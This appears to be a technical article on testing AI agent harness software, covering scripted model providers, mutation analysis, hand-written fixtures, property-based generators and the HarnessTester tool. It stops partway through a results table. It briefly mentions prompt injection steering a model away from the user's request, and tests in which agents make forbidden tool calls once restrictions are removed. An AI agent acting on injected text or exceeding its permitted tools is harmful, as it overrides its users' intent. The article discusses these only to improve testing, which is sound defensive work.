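# Testing AI agent software with generated scenarios and reference implementations

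## Agent software and how it is tested

An AI agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with a program called the harness, which acts on that text. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply names (such as a shell command or a database query), sends back the result, and repeats until the work ends. A fault in the harness can delete a file or leak a password, just as a bad reply from the model can. Testing agent software means running the harness in chosen situations, with or without a real model, and checking what happens.

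### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's computer. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that goes to the model. The prompt contains definitions of the available tools, the rules on which files and networks a command may access, the current folder and, at the end, the user's message. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments.

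In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's documentation, and the model first replies by calling the shell tool with a command that prints the README file. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the prompt under the call's identifier, and sends the longer prompt to the model. The loop stops when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call. Everything from the user's message to that reply is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

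The harness does much more than this outline shows. Each request carries the whole conversation so far, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the conversation gets too long, the harness has to replace the older items with a shorter list that represents them. Codex also keeps each old prompt as the exact beginning of the next one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. A harness bug that didn't involve the model made an early version list some external tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse and made requests slower and more expensive.

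### Harness and model

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, defines the harness as everything that a multi-step agent needs between a person and a model provider: the loop, an adapter for each provider's message format, the permission checks, the stored transcript and the display. The definition excludes the model, the provider's service and the internal workings of individual tools. Joshi also treats the line between harness and model as a trust boundary, so a model's reply counts as a request that the permission checks may refuse.

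Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code. They also traced the code that depends on the model's output in ten open-source agents. This code makes up 22% of the lines on average and 32% of the branches, the points where a program chooses between paths.

One bug they found in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, shows how ordinary these faults can be. Browser Use saves a history of its actions and should mask passwords before it writes the file. The masking code handled text and dictionaries inside a list, but not a list inside a list. A credential in a nested list would therefore always go into the file unmasked, whichever model had supplied the action.

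Harness code, unlike the model, behaves the same way every time if the tester controls everything that reaches it from outside: model replies, tool results, the clock and random numbers. Providers sample a model's replies at random, so the same request may bring back different wording or a different tool call. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a test can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next even though nobody has changed the software.

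In the cleanest version of this idea, from *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), a pure function computes the agent's state from an ordered log of events. A pure function's result depends only on its inputs, so the same log always yields the same state. Most harnesses are not deterministic to begin with, but engineers can make them so with effort. If two tools run side by side and the harness records their results as they finish, the record differs from run to run. Joshi's remedy is to record the results by call identifier. A test that runs across midnight can also break because two parts of the program use different time zones.

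### Scripted providers

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87% of them. About half had some form of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial exercise. Only eight projects tested specifically for attacks such as prompt injection, where text planted in a web page or file steers the model away from what the user asked for. These figures describe what the repositories contain and don't measure how well any of it works.

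To test a harness without the variation of a real model, developers replace the model with a scripted provider, a fake that accepts the harness's requests through the usual interface and returns replies the tester wrote in advance. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, used one at BMW to test an agent that helps drivers. In one test, the scripted replies greet the driver, call the tools that fetch the vehicle's status and the customer's record, and report that all is well. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the real model takes over. The test passes if the agent calls the booking tool with the right appointment number and reason. Because the earlier replies are scripted, the tester doesn't have to repeatedly steer a real model to the point where the driver makes the request.

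Scripts also make rare failures easy to produce. Joshi's scripted provider can cut a reply off halfway, send a malformed event, report an overload or never answer, and a fake clock lets minutes of retries pass in milliseconds. The function that runs a turn in Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, has 62 exits. A set of 65 scenarios without the scripted faults reached 16 of them; once Joshi added 150 fault scripts, the tests reached all 62. These are Joshi's own measurements of a single harness, and reaching an exit does not prove that the code does the right thing there. Still, the gap suggests that tests reach little of the error handling if the fake model returns only complete, well-formed replies.

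A fault relay serves a similar purpose but keeps the real service in place. It sits between the harness and the provider, forwards requests and injects one chosen fault. When Joshi's relay answered every request with an overload error, the harness stopped after about 260 seconds, although its status line showed a stop time ten minutes after the start.

All ten agents in the study by Xiong and colleagues use stand-ins for the model in their tests, yet on average those tests run only 44% of the lines that depend on model output. Coverage ranges from 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's high coverage to reusable helpers that build valid replies and whole sequences of interaction, so that a test can get past the first parser and into the code behind it. Invalid replies can also cause false alarms. One test that Xiong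 and colleagues generated failed because it left a required field out of a tool call and then checked for an undocumented fallback.

A scripted provider cannot show how a real model behaves, because the tester decides its timing, wording and habits. Joshi encountered a small model that wrote its closing message and then, when the harness prompted it to finish, wrote the message again in other words. Ten real runs for each attempted fix showed that an extra sentence in the prompt did not make the repetition less frequent; a rule in the display code removed the duplicate. A script could have tested the display rule, but it could not have revealed the repetition or measured the effect of the new prompt. Joshi therefore calls for scripted tests of the logic, a check of what appears on screen in the installed application, and at least one real run for each family of models. Joshi has not yet met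 this standard for Crewroom, whose recorded real runs cover only one family.

### A conversation rebuilt from events

*Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) studies a small part of a harness, the code that rebuilds the visible conversation in a chat interface. When the user sends a message, the interface shows a local copy at once, and the server's acknowledgement arrives later. The agent's reply comes over a separate connection that the server holds open, and a snapshot of the whole conversation occasionally arrives for users who have reconnected. One message can thus reach the screen by several routes, and the network may deliver an event twice, late or out of order. Faulty code might show the message twice, put it in another session's conversation, or let an old snapshot mark a finished task as running. None of this involves a language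 model. Xu and Tao built the component for their experiment and do not present it as an audit of a deployed product, but the pattern is common in interfaces that handle several agent sessions at once.

### Scenarios, oracles and references

A scenario is a starting state and a sequence of events, messages or tool results. For the chat interface, it might start with an empty session, followed by the local copy of the user's message, the agent's reply and a late acknowledgement. A fixture is a fixed, handwritten test input with the starting state it needs, such as a session in which the event that creates a message arrives twice. A generator is a program or language model that produces scenarios from a specification, a schema or a set of parameters. Given the types of event and the ways delivery can fail, a generator for the chat interface could produce thousands of sequences with random repeats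 and delays.

An oracle is any means of judging whether the observed behaviour is correct. For the duplicated event, it can compare the list of visible messages before and after the second delivery. This checks an invariant, which is a statement that must hold in every run. Here, the invariant is that a repeated event changes nothing. One of Joshi's invariants for the agent loop is that every tool call from the model has exactly one result, matched by its identifier. But software can satisfy an invariant and still be wrong. For example, an interface that never displayed any message would satisfy the rule about repeated events.

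A shadow reference is a second implementation, or a simplified model of the software, that runs on the same scenario without real effects so that testers can compare the two results. For the chat interface, it could be a slow, simple program that waits for all the events, sorts them and builds the conversation once. A divergence is a difference that remains after the tester has removed meaningless ones, such as those in timestamps or randomly chosen identifiers. "Shadow reference" is not an established term. The terms used in the literature are reference models, pseudo-oracles and differential testing, which compares independently written implementations. Xu and Tao wrote a reference implementation, but they used it as the correct version from which to make faulty copies, and their oracle is a set of invariants.

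### The oracle problem

Inputs for the chat interface are easy to generate. Ten distinct events can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, even without repeats or losses, and a short program can produce as many of these as a tester wants. It is much harder to know what the screen should show after each one. If the fourth event arrives but the third never does, the interface could display the fourth, hold it back or request a fresh copy of the conversation, and somebody has to decide which is right. Deciding this for every order would more or less require writing the code that rebuilds the conversation a second time.

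Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, traces the standard account to a survey by Barr and colleagues that predates the wide use of large language models. The survey showed how often a strong oracle is missing, usually because checking outputs takes too much effort. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) says that for many systems, the only way to check an output is to do the system's work again, by hand or through a resource-intensive judgement of meaning.

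Automation has helped with inputs far more than with oracles. Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop run the program, record its output and treat that output as correct. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), tests written by language models also tend to capture what the code does rather than what its developers intended. If the chat interface showed a repeated message twice, such a test would require two copies and would fail once someone fixed the bug. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that a generated oracle's correctness and strength need to be measured separately. An oracle whose assertions are all correct can still check too little to catch a fault.

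A deterministic harness does not remove this difficulty, since a repeatable result can be wrong every time, but it does give the tester a single result to judge. With a real model in the loop, there is no longer a single result, because correctness becomes, in the words of Huo and colleagues, "distributional rather than point-valued". One request has many acceptable responses, and the oracle has to accept them all while rejecting the bad ones. Kohl and colleagues avoid part of the problem by checking actions instead of prose. If a user asks for events in Munich next week, in English, German or Chinese, their test checks for a call to the search tool with the right city. This is a sound oracle for the call, but it does not check whether the agent then reports the search results truthfully.

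Any test of agent software therefore depends on the situations it covers and the method used to check the results. Doing one well does not make up for doing the other poorly, as Xu and Tao found when they planted faults in their chat interface.

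## What hand-written fixtures miss

Xu and Tao planted their faults by mutation analysis, a long-established way to measure how well tests detect faults. The tester takes a program that passes the tests and makes copies of it, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, such as a deleted condition or a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise, the mutant survives.

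The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for regression testing of agents, sets these equivalent mutants apart, which gives

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

A high mutation score is reassuring only if tests that catch small artificial faults also catch real ones. *AgentAssay* states this as an assumption, the coupling effect, which holds that complex faults are linked to simple faults like those that mutants imitate. Just and colleagues provided some evidence for it in 2014, when they showed that mutant detection correlates with real fault detection. Xu and Tao cite that result but still call hand-written single faults an imperfect proxy for developers' mistakes.

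### How a fault escapes a test

A test catches a fault only if the test runs the faulty code, the fault puts the program into a wrong state, and the wrong state changes something the test checks.

Browser Use had a bug that left passwords unmasked when they sat in a list inside another list. A test that never saves a history does not run the masking code. A test that saves a password in an ordinary list runs the code, but the code handles that case correctly. A test that saves a password in a nested list writes the unmasked password to disk, but still passes if it checks only that the file exists. To catch the bug, a test must save a password in a nested list and then search the file for it.

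Line coverage measures only the proportion of lines that the tests run, so two suites with the same coverage can differ greatly in the faults they catch.

### A missing step that passed every check

Xu and Tao began with eleven checks on their chat interface, each tied to fixed scenarios such as a duplicate delivery, a gap in the sequence of events or a late status update. They first validated the checks in the usual way, by running them on a reference implementation they believed was correct and on a version they had broken by removing every protection at once. The reference implementation passed all eleven checks. The broken version failed eight and skipped another because it lacked the functions that check calls.

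This evidence suggests that the suite works, and most test suites never get more scrutiny. Xu and Tao then made five mutants of the reference, each with one protection removed or damaged. One mutant lacked event deduplication, which uses an event's identifier to recognise and ignore repeats. It passed all eleven checks, including the two meant to test repeated delivery.

Two other parts of the program hid the missing step. One was the ordering guard, which discards any event whose sequence number is not higher than the interface's cursor. Events can carry sequence numbers, and the cursor tracks how far the interface has got. Both copies of the event in the fixtures carried a number, so when the second copy of event 4, for example, arrived, the cursor was already at 4 and the guard discarded the copy.

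The fixtures repeated an event that creates a message. The interface stores each message under its identifier, so a second copy overwrites the first with the same content. This keyed update would have left one message on the screen even without a sequence number.

So the checks on repeated delivery were actually testing the ordering guard. The broken version could not have revealed this because it also lacked the ordering guard and the keyed update, so a repeated event did appear on its screen.

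An event can expose the mutant only if it gets past both protections. Agents often send a reply in fragments, which the interface appends to the text it already has. Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, a fixture in which such a fragment arrives twice with the same event identifier and no sequence number. If the text so far is "Your order has" and the fragment is " shipped", the reference shows "Your order has shipped", while the mutant shows "Your order has shipped shipped".

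Overlapping protections are good for users, but they make it hard to test any one of them. Xu and Tao compare this to a familiar problem in safety-critical software, where a decision can depend on several conditions. A coverage rule called MC/DC requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. The same idea applies here to whole protections, but ordinary coverage figures don't measure whether each one changes the outcome on its own.

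### Ten mutants from an outside reader

Adding a check for a known mutant and then reporting that the suite catches it would prove little. Xu and Tao therefore froze the twelve checks and recorded their hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the suite. They then obtained ten new mutants from a critical reader of their manuscript, who had the system description and the titles of the checks but had not seen the fixtures. Xu and Tao implemented all ten and ran the suite once.

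The suite caught five faults. The reference implementation still passed all twelve checks, so the suite was working as before. Because the reader was trying to get faults past the checks, the result measures how the suite does on hard cases, not how many everyday faults it would catch.

Xu and Tao had sorted their checks into five families by the property they test. Each of the four original mutants that the suite had killed from the start failed only checks in its own family. The outside mutants did not follow this pattern. One of them recognised repeats by the message's identifier instead of the event's, which is a fault in handling repeats, but the only check that caught it tests whether a message ends up the same when it arrives by several routes. Knowing that a suite has checks in every family therefore does little to predict which faults it will detect.

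To find out why the other five mutants survived, Xu and Tao replayed each fixture on the reference and on the mutant, saved the full internal state and the visible conversation after every step, and looked for the first difference. Three survivors never differed from the reference. This is an activation gap, where the tests run the altered code but no input makes it behave differently. The other two survivors showed a masking gap, where the internal state went wrong but everything the checks examined still matched the reference.

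One of the three activation gaps concerned the displayed status of the agent's run, such as running or finished. Each status update has a version number. Once a run has finished, the reference rejects a "running" update if its version is older than or equal to that of the current status. The mutant rejected only older versions. If the run finished at version 5, the existing fixture then sends an older update, such as version 4, which both the reference and the mutant reject. They differ only on a "running" update with version 5, and no fixture sent one. A stricter assertion could not have caught the mutant, because its behavior was correct on the existing inputs.

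In the masking gaps, the program's internal state was wrong but the conversation on the screen was still right. One mutant stored only the most recent event identifier, whereas the reference stores them all. After events A and B, the mutant holds only B. If A is a text fragment without a sequence number and arrives again, the mutant appends it a second time. No fixture repeated an event after a different one had arrived, so the error never reached the screen. A tester could expose it by adding the sequence A, B, A or by checking the stored identifiers.

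Advice on improving tests often omits this distinction. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system that uses several language-model agents to update test cases, divides surviving mutants into those on lines that no test runs and those on lines that at least one test runs. It treats the second group as a sign of weak assertions and strengthens those assertions. Stronger assertions would have been the wrong fix for three of the five mutants that survived in the chat interface.

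### Seven ways in which inputs can differ

Xu and Tao next asked which kinds of input their fixtures lacked. They listed seven dimensions of input variation that can change the reference's behavior. Before writing new fixtures, they recorded which dimensions the suite already covered and which survivor each uncovered dimension should explain.

| Dimension | Cases to tell apart | Covered by the twelve checks | Survivor it should explain |
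|---|---|---|---|
| Event shape | the event overwrites an item, or appends to it | yes | none |
| Sequencing | the event has a sequence number, or has none | yes | none |
| Event family | the event concerns a message, or the agent's run | no | deduplication works only for message events |
| Redelivery distance | the repeat comes at once, or after another event | no | the program stores only the last identifier |
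| Session identity | identifiers match exactly, or differ only in upper and lower case | no | the program ignores case in session identifiers |
| Version relation | the late update has a lower version, or an equal one | no | an equal version can reopen a finished run |
| Channel order | the acknowledgement comes before the event it acknowledges, or after | no | a late acknowledgement overwrites a fuller status |

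Xu and Tao then added one fixture for each of the five uncovered dimensions, without looking at the mutants' source code. Each new check paired its input with an assertion already in the suite. Each of the five surviving mutants failed the check they had predicted, and the reference passed all seventeen checks. The fixture that repeats an event about the agent's run also killed the mutant that stores only the last identifier, so the dimensions overlap.

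The suite now killed all ten mutants, but Xu and Tao warn against treating this as a second measurement, because they had worked out the dimensions by studying the survivors that they then killed. The repair does show that the inputs were at fault, since the assertions stayed the same and all five written predictions came true. It doesn't show how the seventeen checks would do against unseen mutants, or that there are only seven dimensions. Xu and Tao also built every program in the experiment, and they propose a new round with a different reader and an implementation they did not write.

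### The developer tests of ten real agents

Xiong and colleagues applied mutation analysis to software that people actually use: the model-dependent harness code of the ten open-source agents they studied, with the developers' own tests. In their definition, a harness statement belongs to this code if it depends, directly or through other statements, on a statement that calls a model. In symbols, for an agent *A*,

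LDH(*A*) = { *h* ∈ *H*(*A*) : there is an *s* ∈ *S* with *s* → *h* },

where *H*(*A*) is the set of harness statements, *S* is the set of statements that call a model, and the arrow means that *h* depends on *s*. The dependence may be through data, as when the harness reads the arguments of a tool call, or through control, as when the reply decides which branch runs. Code that sets up the connection to the provider usually falls outside the definition, because it runs before there is any reply.

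The developers' tests ran only 44.27% of these lines on average and killed 33.60% of the mutants. Mutation scores varied as widely between agents as coverage did.

| Agent | Line coverage of model-dependent code | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.2% |
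| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 24.1% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 3.6% |

No test ran the altered code in 38.36% of the mutants. In another 25.92%, tests ran the altered code but still passed, so the tests killed only a little over half of the mutants they reached. The second figure mixes activation gaps with masking gaps because Xiong and colleagues did not compare internal states, as Xu and Tao did. A developer therefore can't tell from the score whether to close these gaps by adding inputs or assertions.

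Two things make the scores inexact. Xiong and colleagues divide by all generated mutants, so any equivalent mutants lower the scores. They also used one tool for Python and another for TypeScript and JavaScript. Kimi Code, Roo Code and OpenClaw have the highest scores in the table and are also the three agents written in TypeScript and JavaScript, so part of their lead may come from differences between the tools' mutants. Neither point could plausibly explain the gap between 71% and 4%.

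Xiong and colleagues also randomly sampled 700 conditions, the points where the code branches, from the model-dependent code. Tests tried every outcome for about a quarter of the conditions, tried only some outcomes for another quarter, and never reached the remaining half. Coverage was best where the possible inputs are written down. Tests tried all outcomes for 38% of the conditions that handle tool calls, whose arguments follow an explicit schema, compared with 18% of those that handle error recovery and 14% of those that coordinate the agent's steps. Testing the latter two kinds requires reconstructing a particular history of replies, results and stored state, which takes much more work than writing a single tool call.

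Developers do test the harness. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications and found that more than 70% of the testing effort went into deterministic parts such as tools and workflows. Prompts appeared in only about 1% of the tests. The effort is in roughly the right place, but the tests tend not to reach the decisions that depend on a model's reply.

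### Faults that break nothing

Faults that let an agent do something it shouldn't are hard to catch with hand-written fixtures. A fixture usually asks the agent to do something it should do and checks that it did. If a developer accidentally deletes a rule that forbids an action, every permitted action still works, so the test still passes.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) measured this on ten workflows in which several agents share the work. In one of them, a customer-service system, a triage agent passes questions to an agent that looks up answers, and passes bookings to an agent that changes seats. The agent that looks up answers is not allowed to change seats. The mutants altered which agents hand over to which, which tools each agent can use, what each is forbidden to do, and what its instructions contain. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran every test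 three times with a real model, GPT-4.1 mini, and used the majority result.

The suite standing in for a developer's quick tests caught 71.7% of the mutants that could change the pattern of tool calls, refusals and handovers, but only 55.9% of those that could lead an agent to make a forbidden call. Of the mutants that only removed a restriction, the three ordinary suites caught between 19% and 28%. To detect such a mutant reliably, a test has to push the agent towards the forbidden tool, and the ordinary suites did that only occasionally and by chance. A fourth suite tried every forbidden combination of agent and tool and caught everything, but this result was guaranteed because its full set of tests was used to decide which mutants counted as detectable.

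The ordinary suites were simple constructions, not tests written by developers, so the percentages may not carry over to real projects. The pattern fits what Dai and colleagues saw in 157 repositories, where tests rarely covered boundary cases, attacks or failures over several tool calls. They also found that 152 of the projects offered several routes to similar powers, such as a shell and a separate file tool. A control on one route may not cover another, so a fixture that confirms the approval prompt for the shell does not test the file tool.

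### The case for keeping fixtures

Hand-written fixtures are still worth keeping, partly because they are easy to read. Most set up a situation, do one thing, and check the result, an order Hasan and colleagues call arrange, act, assert. A reviewer can look at the fixture with the repeated text fragment and see at once what ought to happen. When it fails, the reviewer can tell roughly what is wrong from its name. A failure after several thousand random events usually takes longer to understand.

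Fixtures are also stable. Scripted replies replace the model, so a new failure almost certainly comes from a change in the code. Tests with a real model don't have this advantage. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) removed the tool that an airline's customer-service agent used to cancel reservations. The three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and had previously passed all failed, but the total number of passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because other tasks happened to turn out better the second time. Individual results were also unreliable, as two of those three tasks did not pass again when Yadav repeated the runs with the tool in place.

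In the same experiment, Yadav planted seven defects and counted one as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. The 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the seven, and 90 generated tasks detected one. This was a small pilot with one example of each defect, but it shows that more scenarios don't help much if the tester looks only at the average pass rate.

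Finally, after developers fix a bug, they can keep the input that triggered it as a fixture, which will catch the same bug if it returns. A generator might not produce that input again for a long time.

Careful work can also make a fixed suite much more effective. Kimi Code and Roo Code are about the same size and have a similar number of tests, and both do much better than average. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agent-written code for a networked game engine, reports that its fixed suites killed all but 17 of 567 mutants. Most of the 17 survived because an assertion or an input did not distinguish them from the reference solution, so even a strong suite has the same two gaps. However, single planted faults may be easier to catch than the mistakes in real submissions. Of 493 coding-agent submissions that passed every static, unit and integration test in the benchmark, 209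 failed at least one test of the complete system.

Repairing the chat interface needed only five more fixtures, but identifying the missing inputs took an outside reader and a step-by-step comparison with the reference. One fixture also doesn't cover a whole dimension. The sequence A, B, A exposes a program that stores only one event identifier, but a program that stores two would still recognise the repeat. Exposing that program takes a longer sequence, such as A, B, C, A. Seven dimensions with two cases each already give 128 combinations, and longer sequences add many more. A program can write these out faster than a person can, and Xiong and colleagues responded to the gaps in their ten agents by building a test generator, HarnessTester.

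## Generating inputs for the program around the model

HarnessTester uses a language model to write its tests, but the classic method of generating test inputs doesn't need one. The tester describes what a valid input looks like, and a program draws examples from that description. This method is now called property-based testing, and *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) gave it its usual form. The original tool was about 300 lines of Haskell, and programmers have since rewritten it for dozens of other languages.

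### Properties, samples and shrinking

A property is a rule that should hold for every valid input. For a function that reverses a list, one property is that reversing any list twice returns the original. QuickCheck generates 100 random lists, checks the property on each, and reports a counterexample if it finds one. It starts with small inputs and gradually makes them larger. The tester doesn't have to work out the reverse of any particular list, so properties help when the correct output is hard to specify.

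A random counterexample often contains a lot of irrelevant detail. Well-Typed (2023), a software consultancy, gives the example of the false claim that x − y always equals y − x. A random test might refute it with 38 and 23, which leaves the reader wondering whether those numbers are special. The pair 0 and 1 refutes it just as well and is easier to understand.

Property-based testing tools shrink a failing input. They try smaller versions of it, keep one that still fails, and repeat until no smaller version they try fails. *QuickerCheck* (2024) describes this as a greedy search for a locally minimal failing case, so the search may miss an even smaller failure. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, by Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, reports that developers depend on shrinking to make random failures usable, but that few studies measure how well it works.

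### Sequences of events

A harness responds to a series of events, and each response can depend on what came before, which makes inputs harder to generate. As Well-Typed (2019) explains, a program can write to a file only after opening it, so the generator must track what each step makes possible. In an agent, a tool result makes sense only after the call it answers. Shrinking must preserve these dependencies, because removing a call would leave its result unmatched.

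The usual way to generate valid sequences of steps is to write a simplified model of the system's state. In the Haskell library *quickcheck-state-machine*, the tester writes preconditions, which determine when a step is allowed, and postconditions, which determine whether the system's response is right. The generator uses the model to build a sequence, and the test compares the system's responses with those the model predicts.

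Even a very simple model can expose deep faults. *The sad state of property-based testing libraries* (2024) describes a test of LevelDB, a database library from Google, that used only a list of keys and values as its model. Within minutes, the test found a failure that took 17 steps to reproduce, even after shrinking. Google took weeks to provide a fix, and the same test then found a 31-step failure within minutes. The fault was in a background process that reclaims disk space, and the model didn't represent that process.

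The same model can help find faults that depend on timing. The test runs several steps at once and checks whether running them one at a time, in some order, could have produced the same outcome. This would suit a harness that runs tools in parallel, but most of the libraries in the 2024 survey did not support it.

### Fuzzing and combinatorial testing

Fuzzing also feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, but fuzzers mostly look for crashes. An interface that shows "shipped" twice doesn't crash, so an ordinary fuzzer would miss the fault.

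In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared property tests with fuzzing on widely used programs. Of the 180 bugs they reported from property tests, 156 were wrong results and 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. Fuzzers were better at finding crashes. In 12-hour runs on two C compilers, one fuzzer found 23 crashes and the property tests found four, with none in common. Xu and Tao mention LogicHunter, which combines the two methods by fuzzing agent frameworks and inspecting their state as they run.

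Combinatorial testing chooses scenarios systematically instead of at random. The tester lists the possible values of each input dimension and picks a small set of scenarios in which every pair of values from different dimensions occurs at least once. Six scenarios can cover every pair across the chat interface's seven dimensions, whereas covering every combination would take 128.

Testing every pair of choices can miss a bug that depends on three. For example, if a scenario may or may not repeat an event, a missing deduplication step shows up only when the event repeats, appends text, and has no sequence number. The tester would have to cover every triple to be sure of catching it. Combinatorial testing does guarantee that every combination of the chosen size is tested, while random generation only makes this likely.

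### A generator for the chat interface

A generator for the chat interface could start with an empty session and produce a stream of events with distinct identifiers. Some events overwrite a message, and others append a non-empty fragment of text. Some carry sequence numbers. The generator sometimes repeats an event with the same identifier, and the test checks that the repeat doesn't change the visible conversation.

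Suppose that each stream has one opportunity for a repeat. The generator takes it with probability 0.2, leaves out the sequence number with probability 0.5, and chooses an event that appends text with probability 0.5. If these choices are independent, the probability that a stream exposes missing deduplication is

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The probability that at least one of 100 streams does so is

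1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

A run of 100 streams takes a computer very little time and would have a 99.4% chance of including the revealing case, which none of Xu and Tao's original eleven checks included.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the generator repeats an event with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, the chance of exposing the fault over 100 streams falls to about 39%. The independence assumption matters even more, because an author who has only seen text fragments with sequence numbers might write a generator that always numbers them, and then no number of runs would expose the fault.

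After a failure, shrinking could reduce a stream of 40 events to little more than one fragment delivered twice. The generator should store the repeat as an instruction, such as "deliver event 7 again", not as a separate event. Otherwise, the shrinker might change the identifier of one copy. It would then be correct for the interface to append both fragments, but the test would report a fault.

### Session names that differ only in case

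Another of Xu and Tao's mutants ignores case in session names, so an event for the session "Build" can change the session "build". To expose this fault, a stream needs two names that differ only in case, so more streams would not help.

Independent random names almost never meet this condition. If each letter can be upper or lower case, there are 52⁸ (about 53 trillion) eight-letter names. Only 255 of them differ from a given name in case alone, so a second random name has about a 1 in 210 billion chance of being one of them. Even a million streams would almost certainly not produce such a pair.

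The solution is to derive the second session's name from the first. In a tenth of the streams, say, the generator could copy the first name and change the case of one letter. A set of 100 streams would then contain at least one such pair more than 99.9% of the time. An event sent to one session in the pair must leave the other unchanged.

But whoever writes the rule must already suspect that letter case might matter. Xu and Tao suggest other variations, including extra spaces and different Unicode encodings of the same character, and a generator that only changes letter case would produce none of them. A generator covers far more combinations than a list of fixtures, but it still reflects its author's assumptions about what can vary.

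Language models make the same kind of mistake when they write generators. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to find planted bugs in Python libraries by writing property tests. In a sample of the failures, 31% came from filters that discarded the inputs that triggered the bug, and another 31% came from generators whose range of values did not include them. Even a correct property would have missed the bug in these cases.

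### Valid inputs and extreme inputs

A generator should produce unusual inputs, but most purely random data never reaches the code behind the parser. A random string is almost never a valid tool call, and the harness will reject even a well-formed call if it lacks a required field or names a tool that doesn't exist.

One way to get valid inputs is to generate them at random and discard the invalid ones, but this skews the sample that remains. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and keeping only the sorted ones. In one run, 81 of the 100 lists they kept had at most one element, because short lists are much more likely to be sorted by chance. Only the other 19 could have caught a fault that affects longer lists. When valid inputs are very rare, their tool, QuickCheck, stops after 1,000 attempts and reports how many it found.

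It is usually better to build valid inputs directly, for example with a generator that produces sorted lists. This takes more work as the rules become more complicated, and *Beginner's Luck* (2016) notes that writing such a generator is sometimes a research contribution in its own right.

Strict validity has a drawback too. Some of the tests that Naziri and colleagues studied discard any query the database rejects, so they can't detect when the database wrongly rejects a valid one. A harness test that ignores every tool call the harness refuses would likewise miss valid calls that the harness wrongly refuses.

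A sensible compromise for a harness is to start from a valid exchange and push one part of it to an extreme. For example, a tool call might keep its required fields but contain an empty string, a very long path or a list nested inside another list. A separate generator can produce deliberately invalid exchanges to test a different property, such as whether the harness reports the error and runs no tool.

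### HarnessTester

HarnessTester is the most direct attempt to solve this problem for agents. Xiong and colleagues define "contracts" as the requirements that parts of a harness place on one another, such as the fields in a tool call, the order of calls and results, and the state that must exist before a step can run. A test that breaks a contract either stops too early or fails for a reason that could not arise in real use.

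HarnessTester finds model-dependent code that the existing tests don't reach and uses a language model to write a test for it, without first extracting a complete list of contracts. The prompt's general rules for a realistic set-up are to give replies and tool results the form they have in the running program, recreate the history that leads to the target, and put fakes where the code will use them. The prompt also includes an instruction to test different behaviours instead of variations on the same one.

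The model can look up definitions as it works. If the target needs an "Action" object from another file, the model requests the definition by file and name. A search of the parsed source code returns it, showing which fields and types a fake action must have. HarnessTester then runs another round on whatever remains uncovered.

HarnessTester found the password bug in Browser Use by placing the nested list in a valid action and building a valid model output and history around it, so that the test reached the masking code. The input is a single concrete example, as in a handwritten fixture, not a sample from a distribution. CoverUp, the strongest general-purpose Python test generator in the comparison, missed the bug, as did a version of HarnessTester without the contract support.

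Xiong and colleagues gave HarnessTester and four general-purpose generators two hours on each project, all with GPT-5-mini. HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.8 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.4 points. Its average line-coverage gain was 76% larger than that of the best general-purpose generator for each agent, and its gain in mutation score was 70% larger. Without the contract support, the coverage gains were about half as large.

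The benefit varied between agents. The mutation score rose by 43 points for SWE-agent but by only 0.39 points for OpenClaw, whose codebase is so large that two hours of test generation made little difference. The new tests killed 185 more of OpenClaw's nearly 47,000 mutants.

To see whether these gains help find real bugs, Xiong and colleagues collected 250 bugs that the tests at the time had missed and developers had since fixed. They compared HarnessTester with CoverUp on the Python agents and with Qodo Cover on the others.

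| Tool | Bugs found, out of 250 | False positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 |
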